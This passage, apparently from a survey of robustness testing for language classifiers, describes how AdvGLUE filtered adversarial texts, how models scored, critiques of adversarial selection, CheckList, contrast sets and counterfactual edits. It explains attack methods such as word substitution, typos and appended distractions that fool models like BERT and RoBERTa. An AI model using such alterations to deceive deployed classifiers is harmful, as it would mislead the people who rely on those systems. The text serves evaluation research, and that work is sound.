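| Human check of the altered texts | None for this run; other TextFooler texts from the same dataset averaged 3.37 out of 5 for preserving the meaning |

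## Building a fixed adversarial test set: AdvGLUE

A fixed test set avoids most of these disagreements because nobody has to match thresholds or query budgets. The results then depend on how its makers chose the texts. Wang and colleagues describe their choices for AdvGLUE in enough detail for readers to check what the scores mean.

### Five tasks and fourteen attacks

AdvGLUE is an altered version of part of GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks that researchers use to rank language models. It covers five of them:

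| Task | What the model has to decide | Items in the AdvGLUE test set |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 1,420 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 422 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 1,864 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 968 |
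| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 304 |

Wang and colleagues left out CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical, because it has no well-defined automatic attacks. Replacing a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, which changes the correct label. They altered texts from GLUE's public development sets, using all the texts for SST-2 and RTE and a sample of 1,000 for each larger task.

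| Level | Methods | Items in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Words | TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO, CompAttack | 2,546 |
| Sentences, by rewriting | SCPN, T3, AdvFever | 672 |
| Sentences, by adding a distraction | StressTest, CheckList | 1,013 |
| Written by people | CheckList, StressTest, ANLI, AdvSQuAD | 747 |

TextBugger introduces typos, SememePSO is the particle swarm attack that takes substitutes from HowNet, and CompAttack is a white-box attack that combines several kinds of word change. AdvFever rewrites sentences with 23 fixed templates. To distract the model, StressTest appends a tautology such as "and true is true", and CheckList adds a random web address or user name. Both also supply hand-written items, for instance on negation and arithmetic, so each counts twice among the 14 methods. For ANLI, people wrote sentence pairs over three rounds to fool a particular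 model. AdvSQuAD comes from Jia and Liang's study of distracting sentences.

### From attacked text to test item

To find weaknesses that different models share, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three surrogate models on GLUE: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They ran the automatic attacks against each surrogate and kept an altered text only if it also fooled the other two.

They then discarded texts from word-level attacks if more than 15% of the words had changed. They used BERTScore to compare rewritten sentences with the originals and kept the most similar ones.

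Crowdworkers checked the remaining altered texts. To qualify, they labelled 20 unaltered texts with feedback and had to get 85% right. Between 33 and 70 of the 100 workers on each task qualified. Five qualified workers then labelled each altered text, which stayed in the set if at least four of them chose the original label.

Wang and colleagues did not apply this curation to the distractions and human-written items, because they considered them valid by definition or already checked by people. These make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test items (35%). The statement on AdvGLUE's website that annotators largely agree on every example therefore depends partly on annotation done by other people.

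The filters also missed some errors. Wang and colleagues print one example that began as two questions about learning martial arts, one at age 26 and the other at 24, correctly labeled "not equivalent". SCPN rewrote the first question as "You can learn MMA at 24?", which made the two equivalent, but the item kept its old label, so a model that correctly answers "equivalent" is marked wrong.

Finally, Wang and colleagues put the items made from 90% of the source texts into a hidden test set and published the rest, 738 items, as a development set. Researchers had to upload their models to a server to get a test score.

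### TextFooler on SST-2, filter by filter

Wang and colleagues measure each attack before and after the filters. The curated success rate counts only successes that end up in the filtered dataset. The filter rate compares it with the attack success rate:

filter rate = 1 − (curated success rate / attack success rate).

On SST-2, TextFooler's success rate averaged 95.38% over the three surrogate models and fell to 8.97% after curation. The filter rate is therefore 1 − 8.97/95.38, or about 90.6%.

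Rates like this are the basis for the claim by Wang and colleagues that around 90% of the generated texts are invalid or ambiguous. But most of the rejected texts never reached a reader. Their appendix splits the filter rate by cause. For every 1,000 successful TextFooler attacks on SST-2, rounded to whole texts, the filters had this effect:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Did not fool all three surrogates | 636 | 364 |
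| Changed more than 15% of the words | 111 | 254 |
| Fewer than four of five readers agreed | 106 | 148 |
| Readers agreed on a different label | 54 | 94 |

People read 254 of the 1,000 texts and rejected 160 of them. That rejection rate of 63% is high, but well below 90%. A text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be a valid adversarial example against BERT.

TextBugger has almost the same filter rate on SST-2, 90.0%, but automatic filters made nearly all of those rejections. People rejected only 22% of the texts that reached them, because typing errors seldom change what a review means. For the five word-level attacks combined, people rejected between 53% and 71% of the texts they saw, depending on the task.

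The readers saw only texts that had already been filtered, so these shares don't estimate how many of an attack's outputs are invalid. When an alteration changes the correct label, all three surrogate models should change their predictions, so the transfer filter probably keeps a larger share of invalid texts than of valid ones. The cap on changed words, by contrast, probably removes a larger share of invalid texts.

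The agreement rule would also reject some unaltered texts. Qualified workers labelled 89.2% of ordinary SST-2 sentences correctly. If five such workers made independent mistakes, at least four would give the right label for

0.892⁵ + 5 × 0.892⁴ × 0.108 ≈ 0.91,

or 91% of the sentences. For MNLI, where the workers' accuracy was 80.4%, the result is about 75%. Up to a quarter of unaltered MNLI pairs might therefore fail the test that Wang and colleagues set for altered ones.

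### How pretrained transformers scored

Every model that Wang and colleagues tested lost more than 30 points. The scores are averages over the five tasks, each with equal weight:

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 | 33.57 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 | 32.65 |
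| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 | 55.41 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 | 43.02 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 | 41.81 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 | 38.91 |

A model's GLUE score was a poor predictor of its AdvGLUE score. Among the six models with ordinary training, ELECTRA had the highest average on GLUE but the second lowest on AdvGLUE.

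People did much better, scoring 85% to 92% on the curated items, depending on the task. Wang and colleagues calculated this accuracy by comparing the label from one of five annotators, chosen at random, with the majority label from all five. They had already removed items on which fewer than four agreed, so the expected accuracy could hardly be below 80%. New readers would probably score lower than the annotators did.

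The last four rows of the table show training methods meant to make models more robust. FreeLB and SMART shift word vectors slightly during training. FreeLB raised RoBERTa's score by 0.26 points, much less than the sampling error of roughly 1.7 points on a single score. SMART raised RoBERTa's score by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's, and InfoBERT lowered RoBERTa's.

The scores in these averages differ widely between tasks. In the next table, the MNLI figure is the mean across its two test sets, and the QQP figure is the mean of accuracy and F1, which balances missed matches against false ones.

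| Task | RoBERTa | With FreeLB | With SMART | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.5 | 61.7 | 50.9 | 58.6 |
| MNLI | 45.2 | 29.6 | 40.8 | 17.4 |
| RTE | 45.4 | 62.2 | 70.4 | 23.0 |
| QNLI | 52.5 | 62.3 | 52.2 | 57.5 |
| QQP | 49.5 | 36.6 | 54.3 | 51.9 |

SMART's advantage comes from RTE, which has only 304 items but counts for a fifth of the score. On the other four tasks, RoBERTa averages 51.4 without SMART and 49.5 with it.

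ELECTRA's low score comes from MNLI and RTE. On the other three tasks, it matches or beats RoBERTa. Its 23% accuracy on RTE is strange because the task has two labels, so guessing would give about 50%. It is also 22 points below RoBERTa, the type of model that the attacks targeted. ELECTRA may be this weak on RTE, but an error in matching its outputs to the labels could also produce such a score, and the paper doesn't give enough detail to rule that out.

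### Which alterations did the damage

Wang and colleagues also give each model's accuracy by type of attack. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa cover most of the range:

| Type of item | Number | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 431 | 42.0 | 56.5 | 65.1 |
| TextBugger | 933 | 32.0 | 57.2 | 74.9 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 324 | 45.2 | 60.5 | 68.0 |
| SememePSO | 496 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 65.3 |
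| CompAttack | 362 | 33.9 | 55.9 | 62.5 |
| Rewritten sentences | 672 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 57.4 |
| Distractions | 1,013 | 24.2 | 41.9 | 47.2 |
| CheckList, hand-written | 303 | 16.3 | 37.8 | 45.1 |
| StressTest, hand-written | 194 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 52.1 |
| ANLI | 193 | 13.5 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| AdvSQuAD | 57 | 10.5 | 35.1 | 54.4 |

Among the automatic attacks, DeBERTa's lead over BERT is largest on typing errors, at 43 points. On distractions, such as a random web address at the end of a question, its lead is 23 points, and none of the ten models reached 50%. This is the most damaging result for the models, because people can easily ignore such additions.

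How damaging distractions appear depends on how Wang and colleagues picked them. They write that these items needed no curation, which would mean they weren't filtered for transfer. But all the distraction examples they print fool all three surrogates. If they kept only distractions that worked, the low scores are weaker evidence of how often distractions work.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most vulnerable to human-written items. The comparison is rough because different types of items cover different tasks. ANLI and the hand-written StressTest items appear only in MNLI, which has three labels, while the word-level attacks appear in all five tasks. The correct answer to every AdvSQuAD item is that the sentence doesn't answer the question, so a model that leans towards "yes" will fail most of them. Many of the human-written items also test reasoning about numbers or negation,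 which a model can get wrong even when no one has altered the text.

### Whether the selection is fair

DeBERTa scores 92.67 on GLUE, which covers easy and hard texts alike, and 60.86 on AdvGLUE, which consists mostly of alterations that had already fooled three models. The fall therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could make DeBERTa mislabel a third of ordinary texts. On SST-2, TextFooler produced a usable item from only about 9% of the texts that a surrogate first labelled correctly. Counting the other 91% as texts that withstood the attack would make the surrogates look very robust. That would overstate their robustness, since the filters also removed valid examples that fooled only one model, but it shows how much the size of the fall depends on how the examples were selected.

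Selection also explains why BERT scored below chance on all five tasks. Wang and colleagues chose many of the items because they had fooled a BERT model, although the BERT model they tested had a different random starting point.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object that this kind of selection can reward a model for being different instead of better. Suppose models A and B each mislabel 100 of the same 1,000 altered texts, with 10 errors in common. If the test set consists of the 100 texts that fooled A, then A scores 0% and B scores 90%, even though they are equally robust. Bowman and Dahl add that selecting only failures removes texts that test skills the selecting model has mastered, so a new model could lack those skills without losing points.

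Wang and colleagues reply that their curation solves the problem, because an item that fools all three surrogates reveals a weakness that models share. They cite ELECTRA's lower score than RoBERTa's, despite different pretraining, as evidence. But that result depends entirely on ELECTRA's odd scores on MNLI and RTE. The surrogates are also closely related, since two of the three are versions of RoBERTa, which is itself a variant of BERT. T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa all beat RoBERTa by 6 to 11 points on AdvGLUE, although their GLUE scores are within 1.3 points of RoBERTa's. They may be more robust, or they may have scored higher because they weren't surrogates.

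Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect of the model used to select test items. They used each of 18 pretrained models in turn to remove easy items from the validation sets of four tasks. They partly fine-tuned each model, trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the texts, and dropped the items that most of these classifiers got right. They then tested all 18 models, with separate fine-tuning, on the items that remained.

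Stronger selecting models produced test sets that were harder for nearly every model. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the items left by the strongest selecting model. The ranking of the models also changed with the selecting model, partly because the scores were close enough for chance to reorder them. Almost every model fell several places when it was the selecting model, and none rose.

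The selection also favoured items on which the original annotators disagreed. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but simple accuracy is an unreliable way to compare models on them in any of these cases.

Phang and colleagues' experiment filtered existing texts, while AdvGLUE alters texts, so the size of the effect may not carry over. ANLI is a closer match because it is part of AdvGLUE. People wrote the examples in its second and third rounds to fool RoBERTa, and Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored well below chance on them while most other models scored about at chance. They caution that, across ANLI and one similar dataset, they could examine only two models that had been used to select examples.

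AdvGLUE handles annotator disagreement better than the method Phang and colleagues tested, since most of its items needed four matching votes. It also follows one of their suggestions by using several surrogate models, though they had a more diverse group in mind. They still consider adversarial selection a workable way to build harder tests, but they recommend evaluating many models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the model that helped create it. For AdvGLUE, this means treating the BERT and RoBERTa scores as biased downwards.

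Bowman and Dahl propose a different use of adversarial data, in adversarial competitions where people would try to find valid examples that each of several systems gets wrong. The systems would be compared by how hard it was to find such examples. No model would be tested on texts selected against another, but people would have to repeat the search for each new model.

### Ageing and leakage

AdvGLUE's surrogates come from the model families of 2018 and 2019, so an alteration that fooled them may not fool a later model. A later extension, AdvGLUE++, uses newer models to generate its texts. On the original leaderboard, the top score rose from 60.86 in August 2021 to 65.45 in July 2022, the date of the last entry.

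The AdvGLUE team released the previously hidden test set with annotations in January 2024, according to the benchmark's website, although an older passage on the same page still describes it as secret. Web text collected after that date to train a language model may include the altered texts with their labels.

Some models may have seen the unaltered texts during pretraining. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) searched C4, a large collection of web pages used for pretraining, for exact copies of inputs from GLUE's test sets. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the share found as under 2% to over 50%, depending on the dataset. AdvGLUE drew on GLUE's development sets instead, but these come from the same sources. *GLaM* (2021) reports that 962 of the 1,000 validation items in ANLI's first round shared a sequence of words with its model's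 pretraining data. Much of that overlap may be in the premises, which often read like encyclopedia entries, and overlap there would not reveal the answers.

Leaked test data can raise scores considerably. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that trained the early language model GPT-2 from scratch with and without texts from four test datasets, including SST-2. Adding the texts improved results on all four tasks. In *Gaperon* (2025), adding complete test sets late in training also substantially affected the final scores.

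Developers can't reliably remove AdvGLUE from a training set by searching for the original GLUE texts, because the altered texts no longer match them exactly. To check a recent model for leakage, testers can attack newly written texts with the same methods and see whether the model does much worse on them than on AdvGLUE.

A test set can lose its value even if it never leaks. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, studied more than 20 models and concluded that current adversarial evaluations are easy to thwart and don't test robustness deeply enough.

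### Average and worst-case scores

AdvGLUE's main score averages over all its attacks, but a real attacker would use whichever one works. Suppose a model labels ten texts correctly and a tester then runs three attacks on each:

| Attack | Texts that the model now mislabels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
| Synonyms | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| Paraphrases | 7 | 90% |
| Mean of the three attacks | – | 73% |
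| Strongest single attack | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| Strongest attack on each text | 1 to 7 | 30% |

The mean overstates the model's robustness. The model withstands most individual attacks, but an attacker who can try all three will fool it on seven of the ten texts. The accuracy under the strongest single attack is also too high, because different attacks succeed on different texts.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends the calculation in the last row, which he calls attack bundling. In his extreme example, each of n attacks fools the model on a different one of n texts. Any single attack then has an error rate of 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, while the bundled attack has an error rate of 100%. In general, the bundled error rate is a lower bound on the worst case, since an untried attack might fool the model on more texts.

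The calculation assumes that the attacker can try several versions before committing to one. Goodfellow notes that this may be unrealistic if the service bans users who experiment, or if the attacker has little time. An average is reasonable when nobody chooses the alterations, as with accidental typos. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) similarly advises testers to choose a method that suits the purpose of the evaluation, since testing a spam filter against outsiders differs from measuring the worst case for a self-driving car.

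The difference can be large. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten image classifiers against one kind of pixel change and then against several. Robust accuracy averaged over the several kinds was 12.3 points lower than for the first kind alone, and worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower, so the average overstated worst-case robustness by 11.2 points. The gap may be different for text attacks.

Averaging remains common in text benchmarks. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* defines a model's robustness as the unweighted mean of its accuracies on a benchmark's subsets.

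AdvGLUE's published results aren't detailed enough to calculate a worst-case score for each text, but the breakdown by attack type shows that such a score could change the models' ranking. DeBERTa has the highest average, yet its accuracy on its weakest attack type, ANLI, is 22.8%, compared with lowest figures of 26.9% for ALBERT and 26.3% for ELECTRA. DeBERTa's lead on the average therefore doesn't extend to its weakest attack type, though the differences are within sampling error and don't show that either model is safer than DeBERTa.

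The annotated releases of AdvGLUE identify the attack behind each altered text and give its original, so a tester can group the items by original text and count a group as correct only if the model labels every version correctly. The tester should also run the model on the originals, because a model that mislabels an original was already wrong before any attack. Groups with more surviving versions are harder to get entirely right, so the tester should report the number of versions per group alongside the score.

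## Writing tests by hand: behavioural tests, contrast sets and counterfactual edits

An automatic attack makes whatever changes its transformation generates and relies on the correct label staying the same. A person can choose a change to test a particular skill, such as handling negation, and can also deliberately edit a text so that its correct label changes. Three methods from 2019 and 2020 use people in this way. CheckList organises small tests of separate skills, contrast sets add edited texts to an existing test set, and counterfactually augmented data uses similar edits for training.

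### The CheckList grid

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took the idea for CheckList from software engineering, where testers often check a program's outputs without looking at its code. The tester fills in a grid. Its rows are capabilities that the task requires, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest at least ten, including vocabulary, negation, names, the order of events, fairness and who did what to whom. Its columns are three types of test:

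- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple texts with known labels, such as "This was a good flight" for sentiment.
- An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the name of a city, and checks that the model's answer stays the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint about an airline should not make the model's answer more positive.

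Invariance and directional expectation tests need no labelled data, because they only compare the model's answers before and after a change to the input. Many of the ready-made transformations in TextFlint and Robustness Gym work like invariance tests.

To write many test texts at once, the tester uses a template. One of those in the paper is

`I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.`

The tester supplies a list of words or phrases for each slot, and the program generates a sentence for every combination. With "didn't" and "can't say I" as negations, "love" and "like" as verbs, and "food", "flight" and "service" as things, the template produces 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, such as "I can't say I like the service". All of them should be classified as negative. With longer lists, Google's commercial sentiment system failed on 76.4% of the sentences.

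CheckList can also use RoBERTa to fill the lists. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative lists.

### Failures in commercial systems

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment systems sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on film reviews. These are some of the failure rates, in per cent:

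| Test | Example or change | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I despised that aircraft." | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Minimum functionality | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
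| Invariance | Add a random web address or user name | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Invariance | Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Directional expectation | Add a negative sentence | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

An invariance failure counts here only if the label changes and the model's probability moves by more than 0.1, so the rates leave out small shifts. Nobody searched for the most damaging changes, so the rates probably understate the risk from a real attacker.

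The two research models did better than the commercial ones on almost every test that didn't require a "neutral" answer, even though the companies advertised their systems for social media and the research models were trained on film reviews.

Ordinary test data can hide such failures. On the film-review sentences that contain some form of negation, BERT was right 91.5% of the time and RoBERTa 93.9%. Many of those sentences presumably contain other clues to the right answer, whereas the template sentences contain little besides the negation.

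A pair of tests can also suggest what a model does instead of using the skill being tested. When recognising duplicate questions, RoBERTa failed on 98.6% of pairs with the same meaning, like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", and on every pair with different meanings, like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?". A model that only checked whether the names came in the same order would fail both tests. This can't be RoBERTa's only rule, because it also treated "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as duplicates.

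### Whether the grid helps testers

Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment system, which already had its own benchmarks for problems such as negation. The team thought of about 30 tests and had time to implement about 20. They found many bugs they had not known about. The team also thought of tests that Ribeiro and colleagues had missed, including tests of hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and of implicit negation, as in "I wish it was good".

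A second study was more controlled. Eighteen people with some training in language processing spent two hours testing a BERT model on duplicate questions, in three groups of six. These are the averages per person:

| | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Texts per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
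| Bugs rated worth fixing, or worse | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People given both the list of capabilities and the templates found almost three times as many bugs as people given neither. Most of that gain came from the list, which takes a few minutes to read. The templates multiplied the number of texts but added less than one bug per person, which could be chance in groups this small. Participants rated the bugs themselves, though a person who had written no tests later gave nearly the same ratings overall.

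### Contrast sets and contrast consistency

CheckList's minimum functionality tests mostly use new texts. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, start from texts in an existing test set and look for gaps in it. In SNLI, for example, the word "cat" almost never appears in pairs labelled entailment, where the second sentence follows from the first. A model can learn to rule out entailment when it sees "cat", and this will help its test score because the same annotator habits shaped both the training and the test data.

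To expose such rules, experts make small edits to a test text that usually change the correct label. If d measures the distance between two texts, a contrast set C(x) is any sample from

{ (x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε },

where x is the original, x′ a nearby text and y′ its correct label. In practice there is no formula for d, and the experts judge what counts as a small edit. Gardner and colleagues recommend that they work without a model's answers in front of them, so that the set doesn't depend on the weaknesses of one model, as AdvGLUE's does.

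A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it labels every text in the set correctly. Contrast consistency is the percentage of sets on which it does so. Gardner and colleagues include the original text in the count. One of their sets comes from a task in which the model sees two pictures and decides whether a sentence about them is true. The answers of models A and B are invented:

| Sentence, shortened | Correct | Model A | Model B |
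|---|---|---|---|
| Two similarly coloured dogs are face to face | True | True | False |
| Two similarly coloured cats are face to face | False | False | False |
| Three similarly coloured dogs are face to face | False | True | False |
| Two differently coloured dogs are face to face | False | False | False |
| Accuracy | | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Consistent | | No | No |

Model B answers "false" to everything and gets 75% of the texts right. Its contrast consistency is 0% because it makes a mistake in every set. A model that got three sets in four entirely right and the fourth entirely wrong would have the same accuracy, but its consistency would be 75%.

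Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each:

| Dataset and task | Original texts | Edited texts | Fall | Consistency | Edits per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2: sentences about pictures | 76.4 | 61.1 | 15.3 | 30.1 | 2.1 |
| IMDb: sentiment | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 | 77.8 | 1.0 |
| MATRES: order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 9.9 | 40.6 | 1.7 |
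| UD English: sentence structure | 64.7 | 46.0 | 18.7 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| PERSPECTRUM: for or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 4.6 | 78.8 | 1.0 |
| DROP: counting and arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 | 39.0 | 1.5 |
| Quoref: whom a phrase refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 29.9 | 1.7 |
| ROPES: applying a paragraph to a situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 1.0 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 | 59.0 | 4.8 |
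| MC-TACO: how often or how long | 38.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |

The datasets use different measures, and larger sets are harder to get entirely right, so the consistency figures are not comparable between rows.

In the IMDb row, BERT mislabelled 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones, and it got at least one version wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. The first two figures add up to 22.0%, so if the accuracy on originals also holds for the reviews in these pairs, BERT almost never got both versions wrong. With two labels, getting exactly one version right means giving both the same label. In roughly 22% of the pairs, then, BERT gave the same answer even though an expert had reversed the opinion.

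The sentence-structure task has a similar problem. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase after "with" belongs to "talks", while in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions of a sentence right only 17.3% of the time, though the same kind of parser scores 95.7% on a standard test of sentence structure. Gardner and colleagues infer that its choice depends mostly on which word "with" usually goes with, and little on the rest of the phrase.

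To check whether the edited texts were simply harder, the researchers took the test themselves on four datasets, with nobody answering items they had written. They scored lower on the edited texts than on the originals, by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. Difficulty therefore explains little of the models' falls on IMDb and ROPES and about a quarter of their small fall on PERSPECTRUM, but it may explain almost half of their fall on Quoref.

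### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

A model is over-sensitive if it changes its answer when it should not, and over-stable if it keeps its answer when it should change it. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (2018) already used these terms for systems that hold conversations. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, define both kinds of failure for classifiers. If f is the model, O gives the correct label and the model labels the original x correctly, then an altered text x′ reveals

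over-sensitivity if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and O(x′) = O(x),

over-stability if f(x′) = f(x) and O(x′) ≠ O(x).

Invariance tests, like the attacks in TextAttack and OpenAttack, detect over-sensitivity, while contrast sets mainly detect over-stability. For example, a model that labels every review "positive" passes every invariance test but fails every contrast set in which the label changes.

Trained models can show the same pattern. Chen, Ji and Evans fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI, once in the ordinary way and once with a method called SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms during training. They then attacked both models with synonyms, which should leave the answer unchanged, and with a single antonym, which should usually change it:

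| Training | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| With synonym replacement | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |

SAFER made the model much more robust to the synonym attack, but the antonym attack shows that the model also became more likely to ignore changes that matter. A tester who ran only the synonym attack would miss this. In one example from Chen, Ji and Evans, a BERT model treats a question about the "sameness" between analog and digital systems as a duplicate of one about the difference between them.

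The antonym figures are probably too high, because an antonym does not always change the relation between two sentences. If a text recommends going out to have fun, changing "the weather is great" to "the weather is bad" does not change the recommendation. Both rows share this weakness, so the rise is better evidence than either figure alone.

If every edit in a contrast set reverses the label, a model that learned to recognise edited texts and reverse its answer could score well without understanding them. The definition of a contrast set also allows edits that keep the label, and a set with both kinds would detect this.

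### Counterfactually augmented data

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used label-changing edits to train models. They asked crowdworkers to reverse the opinion in film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

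The researchers then trained classifiers on the 1,707 original reviews, the 1,707 edited ones, or both. The table lists accuracy on original reviews first, then on edited ones. The SVM is a simple classifier that weighs individual words, and the Bi-LSTM is a small network that reads the text in both directions.

| Training reviews | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
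| 1,700 edits | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of them edits | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |

The SVM trained on the original reviews did no better than guessing on the edited ones. It had learned, for instance, that "horror" suggests a negative review and "romantic" a positive one. Editors had no reason to change such words, so a negative review of a horror film became a positive one that still contained "horror". When the original and edited reviews are combined, "horror" appears about equally often with each label, so the classifier can't use it to predict sentiment. BERT was much less affected, perhaps because its pretraining had exposed it to more varied text.

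Training BERT on the combined data instead of the same number of original reviews lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points on original reviews and raised it by 9.0 points on edited ones. Part of that gain may come from learning how crowdworkers edit. The words they most often inserted to make a review positive included "great", "best" and "amazing", and BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy.

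A classifier that saw only the second sentence of each SNLI pair could label 69% of the pairs correctly. Workers rewrote one sentence of a pair and left the other unchanged, so that the same second sentence appeared with different labels. BERT trained on 500,000 original pairs scored 90.4% on original pairs but only 54.3% on pairs with a rewritten first sentence. BERT trained on 8,300 pairs, most of them edited, scored 73.5% on original pairs and 64.6% on pairs with a rewritten first sentence.

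### The dispute over training on edits

For a harder test of the method, Kaushik and colleagues took the models trained on 3,400 film reviews and tried them on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. In 14 of 15 comparisons, the models trained on originals and edits beat those trained only on originals. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found no such gain for sentence pairs. They trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 pairs from Kaushik and colleagues, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 original pairs behind the edits. On MNLI, which draws on more varied sources, adding the edited pairs to the 1,700 originals helped, but adding the same number of ordinary pairs helped just as much. Huang and colleagues cite a similar finding by Khashabi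 and colleagues for questions about a text.

Minimal edits seem to add little variety. The training set with edits contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size.

One test adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which leaves the correct label unchanged. On this test, RoBERTa did worse when trained with the edits than when trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues speculate that the edits strengthened a link between negation words and the label "contradiction". Kaushik and colleagues' word lists fit this explanation, since "no" is among the words that workers most often inserted to turn a true statement into a contradiction.

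The two papers do not directly contradict each other. The gains on outside texts were in sentiment analysis, where many reviews mention a genre that is irrelevant to the label, and the failure was on sentence pairs. But if writing a new example takes about as long as editing one, as Huang and colleagues assume, there is little reason to pay people to edit training data. They still support using such edits for testing.

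Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, also argue that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. They had a language model rewrite film reviews more freely to express the opposite sentiment. Training on these rewrites improved results on film reviews and on other kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than training on edits by people.

### Cost, blind spots and artificial sentences

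Hand-written tests take less work to produce than training data. Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edit for most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits, although edits for the sentence-structure task took about 15 minutes each. Kaushik and colleagues spent $10,778 on their two datasets. A first CheckList suite can take an afternoon. However, *AutoTestForge* (2025), which proposes an automated alternative, criticises CheckList because its templates are complex to design and it has difficulty testing how capabilities interact.

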